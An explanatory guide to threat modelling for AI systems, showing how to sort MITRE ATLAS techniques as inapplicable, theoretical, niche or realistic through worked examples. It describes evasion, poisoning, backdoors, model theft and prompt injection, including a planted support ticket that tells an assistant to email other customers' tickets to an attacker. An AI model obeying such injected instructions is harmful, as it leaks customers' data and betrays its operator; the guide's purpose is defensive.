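# Deciding which AI attack techniques apply to a system, and which are realistic

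## What is a matrix of AI attack techniques, and why does it need cutting down?

A matrix of attack techniques is a table of the methods that attackers use, or could use, against some kind of computer system. Each column covers one of the attacker's successive aims and lists the known ways of achieving it. The main matrix for artificial intelligence is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a free public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Security teams use it to plan tests, to give their findings common names, and to think through, before a system goes live, how someone might attack it.

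ATLAS lists techniques for attacking systems that range from image classifiers to chatbots to programs that send email on their own, and no single system is exposed to every technique. A team has to cut the list down before using it, and can easily cut the wrong ones.

### How ATLAS is built

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and the two share a vocabulary. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as getting a foothold in a network or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. For example, "AI Agent Context Poisoning" means planting false material in the context an AI agent works from. It has one sub-technique for the agent's memory and another for a single conversation thread. A case study describes one attack or demonstration as a sequence of techniques.

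*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security-training firm CyberDefenders, gives an example of how tactics combine in one attack. In 2020 Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) targeted an internal model that granted or refused requests for cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. In ATLAS, the querying falls under the tactic AI Model Access, the work on the copy under AI Attack Staging, and the wrongful approvals under Impact.

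AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging exist only in ATLAS. The other fourteen tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder phishes for passwords or moves through a company network in much the same way whether or not the target is an AI model.

MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors started the catalogue in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021, and it has grown quickly since. The 2021 figures below come from MITRE's release note *October 2021* (2021), and the 2025 figures from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 count comes from CyberDefenders, and EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives the same totals.

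| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The list grew from 47 techniques and sub-techniques to 112 in four years, and then to about 170 in eight months. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to one project that MITRE ran with sixteen companies. They also report that MITRE now releases updates monthly, so any count applies to only one release, and a team should record which release it used.

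ATT&CK is still far bigger. Its matrix for company networks held 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). That release also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, so the two catalogues are less clearly separate than they were.

### The main families of attack

Most of the AI-specific entries belong to a few families. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the standard definitions in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the access each attack requires. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition in November, which emphasizes agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

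Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. In one experiment, a classifier misread road signs after researchers put black and white stickers on them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate the alteration. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, so they have to search for an alteration that works. With recent methods, this typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries.

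Poisoning means tampering with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model misbehaves. Around 2016 attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to train its spam filter to let their later, malicious emails through. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the researchers had picked.

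Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, reproduces the ATLAS entry for one version, in which the attacker repeatedly queries the model, collects the answers, and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. A fraudster who copied a bank's fraud detector this way could practise against the copy without the bank seeing. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another attack.

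Membership inference means finding out whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so in a simple form of the attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, for example, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

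In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to infer what its training data looked like. With a face-recognition model, the attacker might build a picture that resembles the person the model labels with a certain name. The picture would be a typical likeness for that label, not the original photograph.

Prompt injection is the use of instructions to make a language model act against its operator's wishes. Direct prompt injection comes from the user, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and print its confidential instructions. A jailbreak is a direct prompt injection that aims to get past restrictions on what the model will produce. Indirect prompt injection comes from content that the system reads, such as a web page with a line telling any AI assistant that summarises it to recommend a fraudulent site.

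Both forms work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that somebody typed into a form. The user is the attacker in direct injection but often the victim in indirect injection.

### The parts of a system, and who runs them

Each of these attacks depends on a particular part of the system. In a retailer's customer-support assistant, for example, the training data is the text the model learned from, and the model is the resulting set of numerical parameters, or weights. The prompt is everything the model receives with a given request, including the retailer's standing instructions and the customer's message. A retrieval store holds documents such as the returns policy. The system fetches relevant passages and inserts them in the prompt,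 a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The assistant may also have tools, which are functions the model can call to look up an order, issue a refund or send an email. A language model that can call tools is an agent. Finally, the damage a bad output can do depends on where the output goes. It may do little damage if a person reads it, but if another program runs it as a command with no human check, anyone who can influence the model's output can also influence what that program does.

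A predictive model, such as a spam filter or a credit scorer, has fewer parts: training data, a model, an input, and an output that is a label or a number. A large part of the catalogue therefore doesn't apply to it. In September 2025, MITRE added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques in one release, nearly all of them about agents' memory, configuration and tools, or about retrieval stores. A bank whose only AI system is a credit scorer could skip almost all of them.

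It also matters who runs the model. There are three common arrangements:

- The company uses a hosted model. It sends prompts over the internet to a provider, which trained the model and keeps the weights. The company controls the prompt, the retrieval store and the tools, and not much else.
- The company runs someone else's model, usually one with openly available weights, on machines it controls. It did not see the training and cannot easily tell whether the file contains a backdoor. Attackers can download the same file and practise on it with full white-box access.
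- The company trains a model or adapts one. Adapting usually means fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on the company's own examples. Those examples are now a possible way in for poisoning, and they are also something that the model can leak.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Most companies that adapt a model start from one that somebody else trained, so they take on the problems of both arrangements. For example, Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning.

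Poisoning is still possible with a hosted model, because providers gather training text from the public web, where an attacker can plant material. But the retailer can't inspect or clean that data, so poisoning is a question to raise when choosing a supplier, and there's little point in including it in the test plan.

### Why the whole list misleads as a checklist

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, suggests ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is a good reason to have the catalogue, but working through its 170 entries can easily become a checkbox exercise too. At an hour per entry, a team would spend more than four working weeks on one system, much of it on attacks that have no way in.

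The wasted hours are probably the smaller problem, because some defences make the model worse. Adversarial training defends against evasion by adding doctored inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. It takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Differential privacy protects against membership inference by limiting how much anyone can learn about a single training record, and it also tends to lower accuracy. A hospital may well accept that loss, but a retailer whose model is trained on its own published product descriptions would gain nothing from it, because the data is already public.

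A full list also hides large differences in evidence. Every technique gets its own cell in the table, whether criminals use it every week or one laboratory got it to work once. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 research papers on attacks and defences of this kind between 2021 and July 2024. Several of the case studies in ATLAS, including the evasion of a Cylance malware detector and of Proofpoint's email protection, were also demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild, according to Vassilev and colleagues. CyberDefenders therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the ATLAS case studies as real attacks on real systems.

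Since September 2025, MITRE's data has included a maturity label for the evidence behind a technique, and users can filter the matrix by it. This helps, but the label describes the technique, not a particular system. For example, a method that attackers use constantly against agents is still no threat to a spam filter.

MITRE itself narrows the list when it studies a specific product. In an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, MITRE (2026) mapped the observed behaviour to ATLAS and then picked out the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A team defending one system needs to narrow the list in a similar way, usually without an investigation to start from.

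### Four verdicts

It helps to sort techniques under four headings: inapplicable, theoretical, niche and realistic.

A technique does not apply to a system if any of its preconditions is unmet. A precondition is something that must be true of the system or of the attacker's access for the technique to work. For example, in federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, which combines them into one model. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send malicious updates. Suppose that our retailer trains its sales-forecasting model on one server, from its own records, and accepts no updates from outside devices. This attack then does not apply, however skilled the attacker is, unless the retailer changes how it trains the model. An engineer who knows the architecture can usually settle such cases with a few yes-or-no questions.

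A theoretical technique could work on the system in principle, but it has no practicable route, no gain for an attacker or no harmful result. For example, membership inference might work well on the model that the retailer trained on its published product descriptions. But the attacker would only learn that a description anyone can read on the website was in the training data, and nobody would be worse off. The same attack on the model trained on rare-disease patients could do serious harm. Judging a technique theoretical takes more judgement than ruling it inapplicable, because it depends on guesses about the attacker's motive and the resources the attack needs. People can reasonably disagree about the verdict, and it can go out of date if the attack comes to need fewer resources.

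Niche techniques are practical, but only against an uncommon kind of system. The standard example is an attack on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples from one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the service to misclassify that family. The attack worked because the classifier kept learning from files that strangers sent in, which most companies' models do not do. For a team that runs this kind of classifier, the attack is realistic and belongs near the top of the list, but it does not apply to nearly everyone else.

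A technique is realistic if an attacker with plausible access, skill and motive could use it on the system to cause harm. For example, indirect prompt injection is realistic if the retailer's assistant reads incoming support emails and can issue refunds without a person approving them. Anyone can send an email containing instructions for the assistant, writing those instructions takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the attacker stands to gain money.

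It is also now specific enough to act on. "Injection through the support inbox, leading to a false refund" is an attack vector, meaning a technique (here, indirect prompt injection) tied to one entry point in one system. The retailer can test for it, log it, or remove it by having a person approve each refund.

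## What must be true of a system before a technique applies to it?

A team can reach these verdicts by applying four tests to each technique, in this order:

1. The part of the system that the technique targets exists.
2. The attacker can reach that part.
3. The attacker has the knowledge and control that the technique needs.
4. Success would harm something of value.

A technique is inapplicable if it fails either of the first two tests, and theoretical if it passes those but fails the third or fourth. A technique that passes all four is realistic for this system, but it may also be niche if it would pass them all for few other systems.

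Embedding inversion shows how the tests work. A retrieval store usually keeps an embedding of each passage of text, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a software security foundation, describes how an attacker who can read the stored embeddings can try to reconstruct the text. The attack fails the first test if a chatbot has no retrieval store. Suppose the retailer's assistant has one, but only two engineers can read the database. An outsider's attack then fails the second test, because chatting with the assistant doesn't give access to the embeddings. If someone leaves the database open to the internet, the outsider can read it, but still needs a method that works on this kind of embedding. If the store holds only the published returns policy, the attack fails the fourth test, because that text is already on the website.

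The result depends on the attacker as well as the system. Either of the two engineers would easily pass the second test. Before it starts, a team therefore has to decide which attackers to consider (the public, customers with accounts, employees, suppliers), and it may have to run the tests more than once.

Applying the tests in this order saves work because engineers can usually settle the first two from a diagram of the system, while the last two require estimates of what attackers know and want. But a team that wrongly drops a technique in the early tests will never test for it, which is worse than the hour or so it would waste by wrongly keeping one.

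### Which parts exist, and who can reach them

The OWASP guide, part of the open-source AI Exchange project, includes a decision tree. A team answers questions about its system, and each answer adds threats to a list or leaves them off. OWASP sorts threats into 18 categories, while ATLAS has about 170 entries, so one answer can determine whether a whole group of ATLAS entries applies.

The tree begins with whether the model is generative, meaning it produces content such as text or images. If it is, direct prompt injection goes on the list if an attacker can give the model input and the output could do harm. Indirect prompt injection goes on the list if the system puts untrusted content, such as a job applicant's CV, in the prompt. If the model isn't generative, neither goes on the list. The answer depends on the type of model rather than its task, so a company that uses a language model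 to sort spam has to keep prompt injection on the list, because a spammer can write instructions to the model in an email.

Which techniques apply also depends on who trains the model. If the company trains it, the company has to consider data poisoning, either in its own development environment or in data it obtains from others, and direct tampering with the model during development. If a supplier trains it, the company instead has to consider supply-chain model poisoning, in which the model arrives already altered.

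A company that fine-tunes a supplier's model should include the threats from both answers. Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP recommends recording responsibilities separately for each component, and it makes sense to answer the tree's questions separately for each model.

A company that runs the model itself has to consider runtime model poisoning, in which an intruder changes the model after deployment. If a supplier runs the model, the company has to choose a supplier that prevents this.

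The tree then turns to data that the system inserts in the model's input. OWASP counts retrieved documents, an agent's stored memory and the operator's standing instructions, so the answer is yes for almost every application built on a language model. An attacker might tamper with this data to change what the model does. If the company keeps it in a database for the AI system, or if the standing instructions are sensitive, an attacker might also steal it. OWASP has extra questions for retrieval stores, and several of them are really about reach:

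- Can anyone besides trusted engineers add or influence documents? Shared drives, support tickets, user uploads and web crawls all count. If the answer is yes, an outsider can plant false information or hidden instructions without ever using the assistant.
- Does retrieval respect the permissions on the original documents? According to OWASP, the stores rarely enforce the same permissions, so users may receive passages that they have no right to see.
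- Can anything besides the normal loading process write to the search index? If so, an attacker can change what the system retrieves without touching a single document.
- What happens when retrieval or a permission check fails? If the system answers anyway, an attacker can cause the failure on purpose.

Evasion applies only if the system performs a classification task, such as detecting spam or fraud. Teams should read "classification" broadly enough to include models that output a number, since a loan applicant could adjust an application to raise their credit score. OWASP points out that attackers can also look for loopholes in systems that use hand-written rules instead of a trained model.

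### What the attacker has to know and control

Passing the first two tests means only that there is a way in. For the third test, Vassilev and colleagues provide a list of attacker capabilities, six for predictive models and four for generative ones. Three appear on both lists, which leaves seven in all. Six of them are things that an attacker can do:

- Training data control means adding or changing some of the training examples. Data poisoning requires it.
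- Model control means changing the model's parameters. In federated learning, someone who controls a participating device has a degree of it. With generative models, attackers can get it through openly available weights or a public fine-tuning service.
- Testing data control means altering the inputs that the deployed model receives, as in evasion.
- Source code control means changing the code of the learning algorithm, including any third-party libraries it uses. These are often open source.
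- Query access means sending inputs to the model and receiving its outputs. Direct prompt injection, black-box evasion, model extraction and most privacy attacks work this way.
- Resource control means changing documents or web pages that a generative model will read while it is running. Indirect prompt injection depends on it.

The seventh item, label limit, is really a restriction. The attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. Suppose the retailer collects product photographs from strangers and has its own staff label them. Poisoning with wrong labels then fails the third test, but clean-label poisoning passes because researchers designed it for attackers with no control over the labels.

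Controlling a model helps an attacker only if it is the copy that the target system runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. This may be a serious problem for society, but it doesn't change the retailer's copy. To replace that copy, the attacker would have to get the altered file onto the retailer's machines, for example by publishing it under a plausible name and waiting for an engineer to download it.

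According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks on predictive models in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's later inputs. A team can therefore mark a backdoor as theoretical if an attacker could control only one of these. An attacker who controls the training code is an exception, because they may not need to alter the data. Such an attacker is a particular concern if the company outsources its training.

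Query access also varies in what the service returns and how many queries it allows. Some services return only an answer, while others also return the model's confidence in it or let the user adjust how the model chooses its words. OWASP's *Input threats* notes that many attacks rely on this richer output. The number of queries matters because attackers often have to experiment. The same guide gives medical imaging as an example of a setting that naturally limits queries. If every attempt requires another scan of a patient, an attack that takes hundreds of attempts is impractical, even for an attacker with query access.

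Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of gray-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box attacks. In a gray-box attack, the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters, or might have data that resembles the training data. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since these use only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks are mainly used to test a system against the worst case.

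An attacker's lack of knowledge about a private model is often a weak reason to dismiss a white-box technique as theoretical. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which text strings optimised against open-weight models also worked on closed ones. OWASP likewise warns that query limits don't help much if the attacker can practise on the same model or a similar one.

An attacker can also use one technique to meet the preconditions of another. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker breaks into a development environment, steals the model, and uses the copy to prepare inputs for the deployed system. If a technique seems theoretical because the attacker knows too little, the team should check whether another technique on its list would supply the missing knowledge.

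### Whether success would do harm

The rest of the OWASP tree mostly covers what an attack could damage, which is the fourth test. It adds four threats to the list only if the company trains or fine-tunes the model on sensitive data: disclosure of the data in the model's output, model inversion, theft of the data from the development environment, and membership inference. Membership inference matters only if being in the data is itself revealing, as with a model trained on criminal histories. The same questions apply to retrieved documents, because their contents can also end up in the output.

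According to OWASP's guide, a company doesn't have to protect against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data, if that data isn't sensitive. The author acknowledges that this sounds obvious but reports having seen many protections against threats that effectively don't matter. This is one practitioner's experience, without figures, but unnecessary protections can have a downside, since adversarial training and differential privacy tend to reduce accuracy.

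A model needs protection if the company trained or fine-tuned it and it is either valuable intellectual property or something attackers might want to evade. The threats that then apply are copying the model through queries, stealing it from the running system and stealing it from the development environment. A team could easily overlook the risk of evasion, which means a fraud detector needs protection even if it has no market value.

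If the inputs are sensitive, input data leakage also applies. In a system with a retrieval store, the inputs include the documents that the system adds to the prompt, so an employee's harmless question may be sent to the model along with confidential company files. If the model writes text, its output might contain a conventional attack, such as malicious code that runs in the browser of anyone who views the output on a website. Resource exhaustion, in which someone overuses the model until it becomes slow or expensive, applies to every system.

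A model's ability to trigger actions increases the harm that existing threats can do, but it adds no new threats. OWASP's examples of actions range from adding a database entry to closing a watertight door on a ship. A prompt injection that closes the door deserves much more attention than one that produces a rude sentence, even if both use the same technique.

The fourth test can also rule out a threat that looks serious. OWASP describes an agent that is open to indirect prompt injection, in a company that worries only about leaks of sensitive data. If the system has no way to send data to an attacker, the threat remains theoretical and the company doesn't have to address it. This holds only as long as leaks are the only worry. If the agent could also delete the data, an attacker could do harm without sending anything out.

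Companies may judge the same chatbot output differently, depending on what they consider harmful. OWASP leaves it to each company to decide whether it is a problem if a user tricks the model into saying something offensive and is then offended, or if the model provides a recipe for poison that users could get from many other AI systems. A children's publisher and a firm of chemical engineers would probably decide differently.

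The fourth test also covers motive, since an attack that nobody wants to carry out does no harm. OWASP gives the example of a spammer, who gains by adding words to an email that get it past a filter. It contrasts this with a patient whose doctor uses a model to diagnose skin disease from a photograph. Evasion by the patient is theoretical, because the patient gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis and usually has no way to cause one except by painting the skin.

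But OWASP also gives an exception, in which the patient might want a false diagnosis to claim compensation from a restaurant whose food supposedly caused the disease. The model and the kind of photograph are the same, but the verdict changes because money now depends on the diagnosis. The assumed motive is therefore worth recording next to each verdict, so that someone can later see which assumption failed.

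### Preconditions by attack family

The table below combines the capabilities from Vassilev and colleagues with the questions from OWASP. The second column covers the first test, the third column covers the second and third tests, and the last column covers the fourth.

| Attack family | What the system must have | What the attacker must be able to do | When success does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A model that makes a judgement, such as spam or not spam | Alter the input, and either know the model or try repeatedly | Someone gains from a wrong judgement |
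| Data poisoning | A model that learns from data others can influence | Add or change training examples | The resulting errors matter |
| Backdoor | A model that learns from such data, or whose training code others can change | Plant a trigger during training and present it later | Someone gains from errors on the trigger |
| Model poisoning | A model file from outside, updates from outside devices, or a deployed model that an intruder could alter | Change the parameters of the copy in use | The resulting errors matter |
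| Model extraction | A model that isn't already public | Send many queries and collect the outputs | The model is valuable, or a copy would help with evasion |
| Membership inference | A model trained on separate records | Query the model, preferably with confidence scores | Being in the data is itself sensitive |
| Model inversion | A model trained on data that isn't public | Query the model, usually many times | The training data is sensitive |
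| Direct prompt injection | A generative model | Type into the prompt | The output can hurt someone or trigger an action |
| Indirect prompt injection | A generative model that reads outside content | Change some of that content | The output can mislead the user or trigger an action |
| Tampering with inserted data | A retrieval store, agent memory or standing instructions | Write to the data or to its sources | People or programs rely on the answers |
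| Resource exhaustion | Any model | Send many or costly queries | An outage or a large bill matters |

Six of these families (evasion, model extraction, membership inference, model inversion, direct prompt injection and resource exhaustion) need only the access an ordinary user has, at least in their black-box forms. For a system open to the public, the second test will seldom rule them out, so the verdict depends on how many queries the attack takes and what the attacker would gain. The poisoning families need access to training data, code or model files, so a company that trains only on its own records can often rule out poisoning by an outsider early.

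The table is less reliable for attacks by insiders. An employee who prepares the training data already has the access that data poisoning requires, whatever the company has done to keep outsiders away. OWASP mentions disgruntled employees as possible attackers. A team that considers only outsiders should record that choice.

### What moves to the supplier

Model poisoning can apply to a company that uses a hosted model, even though the company has no training set, training code or model file of its own. The supplier has all of those parts, and a poisoned model could approve false refunds for a retailer's customers no matter who trained it.

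OWASP advises companies that can't apply a protection themselves to require it from the supplier and check the evidence. But it acknowledges that suppliers are typically not very open about their security measures. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the company can reduce the risk itself, accept it, or choose another supplier.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from outputs that an attacker controls. For example, if a retailer has a person approve each refund its model requests, it has some protection against both a poisoned model and prompt injection, and it doesn't need to know which of them caused a strange request.

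If someone steals the supplier's general-purpose model, the supplier bears most of the loss, so the retailer can reasonably treat model theft as theoretical. This doesn't hold if the retailer has fine-tuned a hosted model on its own customer records, because a thief might recover some of those records.

Much of the work stays with the customer in any case. Besides the prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions, OWASP lists the application itself, user identities, handling of outputs, and monitoring. Hosting also makes one threat more pressing, because the model has to read its input, so sensitive prompts exist in readable form on someone else's machines. OWASP recommends asking the supplier:

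- where the model runs, since a "private instance" may mean a private interface to a shared model
- how long the supplier keeps the data, and whether a court could make it keep more, as happened to OpenAI for a time
- what the supplier logs, and whether people or programs monitor it
- whether the supplier trains on customers' inputs, which OWASP thinks is untrue in the vast majority of cases

Hosting can still be the safer choice. OWASP points out that a supplier may protect its machines better than the customer could protect its own.

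When a supplier is responsible for handling a threat, the team should record that threat in its own entry, with the supplier's name and any evidence the supplier has given, rather than mark it "inapplicable".

### Whether labels in the catalogue can do the filtering

A catalogue could save readers some of this sorting by labelling each entry with the kinds of system it concerns. ATT&CK has worked this way for years, with separate matrices for company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. A company with no industrial machinery can skip the industrial matrix. MITRE counted 78 techniques in that matrix in its October 2026 release, and the same number in the mobile one.

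ATT&CK's entries also list platforms, such as operating systems. MITRE says the catalogue reflects the platforms that attackers are known to target. One technique, which hides malicious code in the memory that Windows programs use for their windows, lists Windows as its only platform, so a company that runs only Linux can rule it out without reading further.

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has a platform field that distinguishes between kinds of system, with values including Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. Earlier data was much less helpful. In a 2025 export that MISP reproduces, the platform for the entry "Physical Countermeasures" is just "ATLAS", which doesn't help a reader choose between systems.

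The labels are still a coarse filter. Among the first 30 techniques and sub-techniques in the file, 14 carry only the Enterprise label and 14 carry all three AI labels. One, about acquiring agents' configuration files, carries only the agentic AI label, and one carries all four labels. Filtering these 30 for either predictive AI or generative AI leaves the same 15 entries. These entries mostly describe how attackers gather information and prepare, and the type of model may matter less at that stage than later in an attack.

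Filtering by label can also remove techniques a team needs. "Physical Countermeasures" covers patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts to confuse a model, and laser pointers to disrupt its sensors. MITRE labels it Enterprise only, apparently because it appears under acquiring infrastructure. A team that runs a camera-based classifier would lose this entry if it filtered for predictive AI. It would also lose the entry on buying expired web domains, which attackers can use to slip poisoned examples into public datasets. A safer filter for any AI system would keep the Enterprise entries along with those for the right type of model.

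The platform field also can't replace asking who trains the model, who runs it and who can reach its data. ATLAS's entry on compromised models from outside sources carries all three AI labels, reasonably, since any type of AI system might use such a model. But the attack doesn't apply to a company that trained its only model from scratch, and only someone who knows the system would know that.

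## What does the filter leave for three different systems?

As an illustration, take three invented systems and apply the four tests to each:

- A bank has a classifier that stops fraudulent card payments. Its own staff trained the model on a fixed set of past transactions, which investigators had labelled. The model runs on the bank's servers, and outsiders see only "approved" or "declined".
- An online shop has a support assistant that uses a hosted language model. It answers customers in a chat window, retrieves passages from help pages and past support tickets, and can send email to any address without a person's approval. Anyone can file a ticket.
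- A marketplace for second-hand goods has a phone app that checks sellers' photos for banned items, such as weapons. The image classifier runs on the seller's own phone, before the photo goes online. The company trained it on product photographs that its staff had taken.

The attackers are card thieves, customers and sellers, all outsiders who use these systems the way anyone can. The example leaves out employees and anyone who has already broken into a company's servers. The twelve techniques come from ATLAS, with plainer names. "Supplier" marks a threat that the model's provider has to handle.

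| Technique | Bank's fraud classifier | Shop's support assistant | Photo classifier in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a full copy of the model | Inapplicable: the file stays on the bank's servers | Supplier: the provider holds the weights | Realistic: every phone with the app holds the file |
| Evasion calculated from the model | Theoretical: outsiders have no copy to calculate from | Inapplicable: there is no classification to evade | Realistic: a seller can work from the file |
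| Evasion by trial and error | Realistic: a thief can vary payments and see which go through | Inapplicable: there is no classification to evade | Realistic: a seller can test any number of photos in private |
| Poisoning the training data | Inapplicable: outsiders can't add to the fixed set | Supplier: the provider chose the training text | Inapplicable: staff took every photo |
| Tampering with the running model | Inapplicable: outsiders can't reach the file | Supplier: the provider runs the model | Realistic: a seller can change the copy on their own phone |
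| Copying the model through queries | Theoretical: each query is a card payment and returns one word | Theoretical: anyone can rent the same model | Theoretical: taking the file is easier |
| Membership inference | Theoretical: a match shows only that someone banks there | Supplier: only the provider trained the model | Theoretical: the photos show products, not people |
| Direct prompt injection | Inapplicable: the model follows no instructions | Realistic: a customer can ask for other people's tickets | Inapplicable: the model follows no instructions |
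| Indirect prompt injection | Inapplicable: the model follows no instructions | Realistic: a ticket can contain instructions | Inapplicable: the model follows no instructions |
| Planting documents for retrieval | Inapplicable: there is no document store | Realistic: new tickets enter the store | Inapplicable: there is no document store |
| Sending out data through a tool | Inapplicable: the model has no tools | Realistic: the assistant can email a stranger | Inapplicable: the model has no tools |
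| Overloading the model | Theoretical: a flood would take thousands of card payments | Realistic: every message costs the shop money | Theoretical: a seller would slow down only their own phone |

The totals are:

| System | Realistic | Theoretical | Inapplicable | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Support assistant | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Photo classifier | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

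No technique is realistic for all three systems, and only evasion by trial and error is realistic for two. The marketplace's test plan would be almost useless to the shop.

A system can have a short list and still be unsafe. The bank's one remaining technique is a way to steal money, and the bank may well spend more on defending against it than the marketplace spends on its four. The totals also depend on which techniques were checked. If each team went through the whole catalogue, the assistant's list would probably grow the most, because the catalogue has many entries on agents.

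Some of these verdicts are debatable. If the bank's training set contained only customers whom investigators had suspected of fraud, learning that someone was in it would be damaging. Membership inference would then stay theoretical only because "approved" or "declined" gives an attacker so little information.

### Why the three lists differ

Because the assistant can send email, an attack could leak data as well as produce a bad answer. OWASP lists three conditions for such a leak, known as the "lethal trifecta": an attacker can get text into the model's input, the model can reach sensitive data, and it can send data to the attacker. The assistant meets all three. An attacker could file a ticket about late deliveries and include an instruction to email the attacker any other tickets the assistant can see. When another customer asks about a late delivery, the system might retrieve that ticket,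 and the assistant might follow the instruction.

Hosting removes four techniques from the shop's own list, including tampering with the running model. The five realistic techniques remain, because four come from parts the shop controls (the chat window, the document store and the email tool) and the fifth runs up the shop's bill. Changing its own design would therefore help the shop more than switching to a more secure provider.

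The marketplace's model, by contrast, runs on the phones of the sellers who might attack it. The copy on a seller's phone decides whether their photo goes online, so a seller can gain by altering that copy. A seller can also use it to test photos until one gets past the model, and the company won't notice because the failed attempts never reach its servers.

### Attacks on models inside phone apps

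A good deal of research examines what attackers can do with a model on a phone. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on phones and similar devices, covers 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences.

Stealing the model often works. The largest study in the review covered about 210,000 Android apps and had a success rate of 49% across all models, or 34% across unique models. In another study, of 1,511 apps, 83% of the models could reportedly be reused.

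Having the file doesn't immediately give an attacker white-box access. Developers often compile a model into a version that can only make predictions and doesn't support calculating an evasive input, so the attacker first has to reconstruct the original from it. Researchers have done this, and one method reached 99% recovery on 18 models.

The results for evasion and tampering are similar:

- In a white-box study of 1,250 apps, 47% were vulnerable to evasion.
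- A black-box attack succeeded 67% of the time against ten real apps. Another reached 99% with 77 queries.
- An attack that adds a backdoor to a finished model worked on 54 of 116 apps, and the backdoor recognised its trigger 93.5% of the time.
- Another attack interfered with how the app prepares the input, and succeeded 82% of the time on 320 apps. A seller might therefore not need to touch the model at all.

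These percentages measure different things, so averaging or ranking them makes little sense. Researchers produced them with time and expertise that few sellers have. The studies support the claim that a seller could attack the model, but they don't show that sellers do. A seller who wants to list a banned knife would probably try photographing it from a different angle first.

Hiding the model helps only somewhat. In one attack, researchers worked out a model's architecture from the timing of operations on a phone's graphics chip, with 97.2% accuracy even after the developer had disguised the operations' names. Some phones can run a model in an isolated part of the processor, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly bypassed this isolation.

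The review also found that evasion and related attacks made up about a third of the attack papers, but none of the defence papers dealt with them. About half of the defence papers were on protecting the model as intellectual property. The search covered only work on models that run on devices, so the marketplace could still use general defences such as adversarial training.

Membership inference reached 92% accuracy on five datasets of people's physical activity, so it could easily be a realistic attack on a health app trained on patients' movements.

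### Changing one fact in each system

The verdicts can also change when a team alters one feature of a system. Suppose the bank's classifier starts learning from customer feedback, the assistant loses its email tool, and the marketplace moves its model from the phone to a server.

| Change | Becomes realistic | Stops being realistic | Realistic techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier learns from feedback | Poisoning the training data | Nothing | 1 before, 2 after |
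| Assistant loses email | Nothing | Sending out data through a tool | 5 before, 4 after |
| Photo classifier moves to a server | Copying the model through queries; overloading the model | Getting a full copy; evasion calculated from the model; tampering with the running model | 4 before, 3 after |

Suppose the bank texts customers about each suspicious payment and trains the model on their replies. A gang that controls some accounts could make odd payments, confirm them as genuine, and gradually train the model to accept the pattern. It could then use the same pattern with stolen cards. Poisoning is much easier here because the gang controls both the examples and their labels. The attack might still fail if the gang's replies were a tiny share of the total, so the bank would want to know how many accounts it takes to shift the model.

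This kind of poisoning is realistic for the bank but probably niche, because few companies let strangers label their training data. Learning from outcomes in general is more common.

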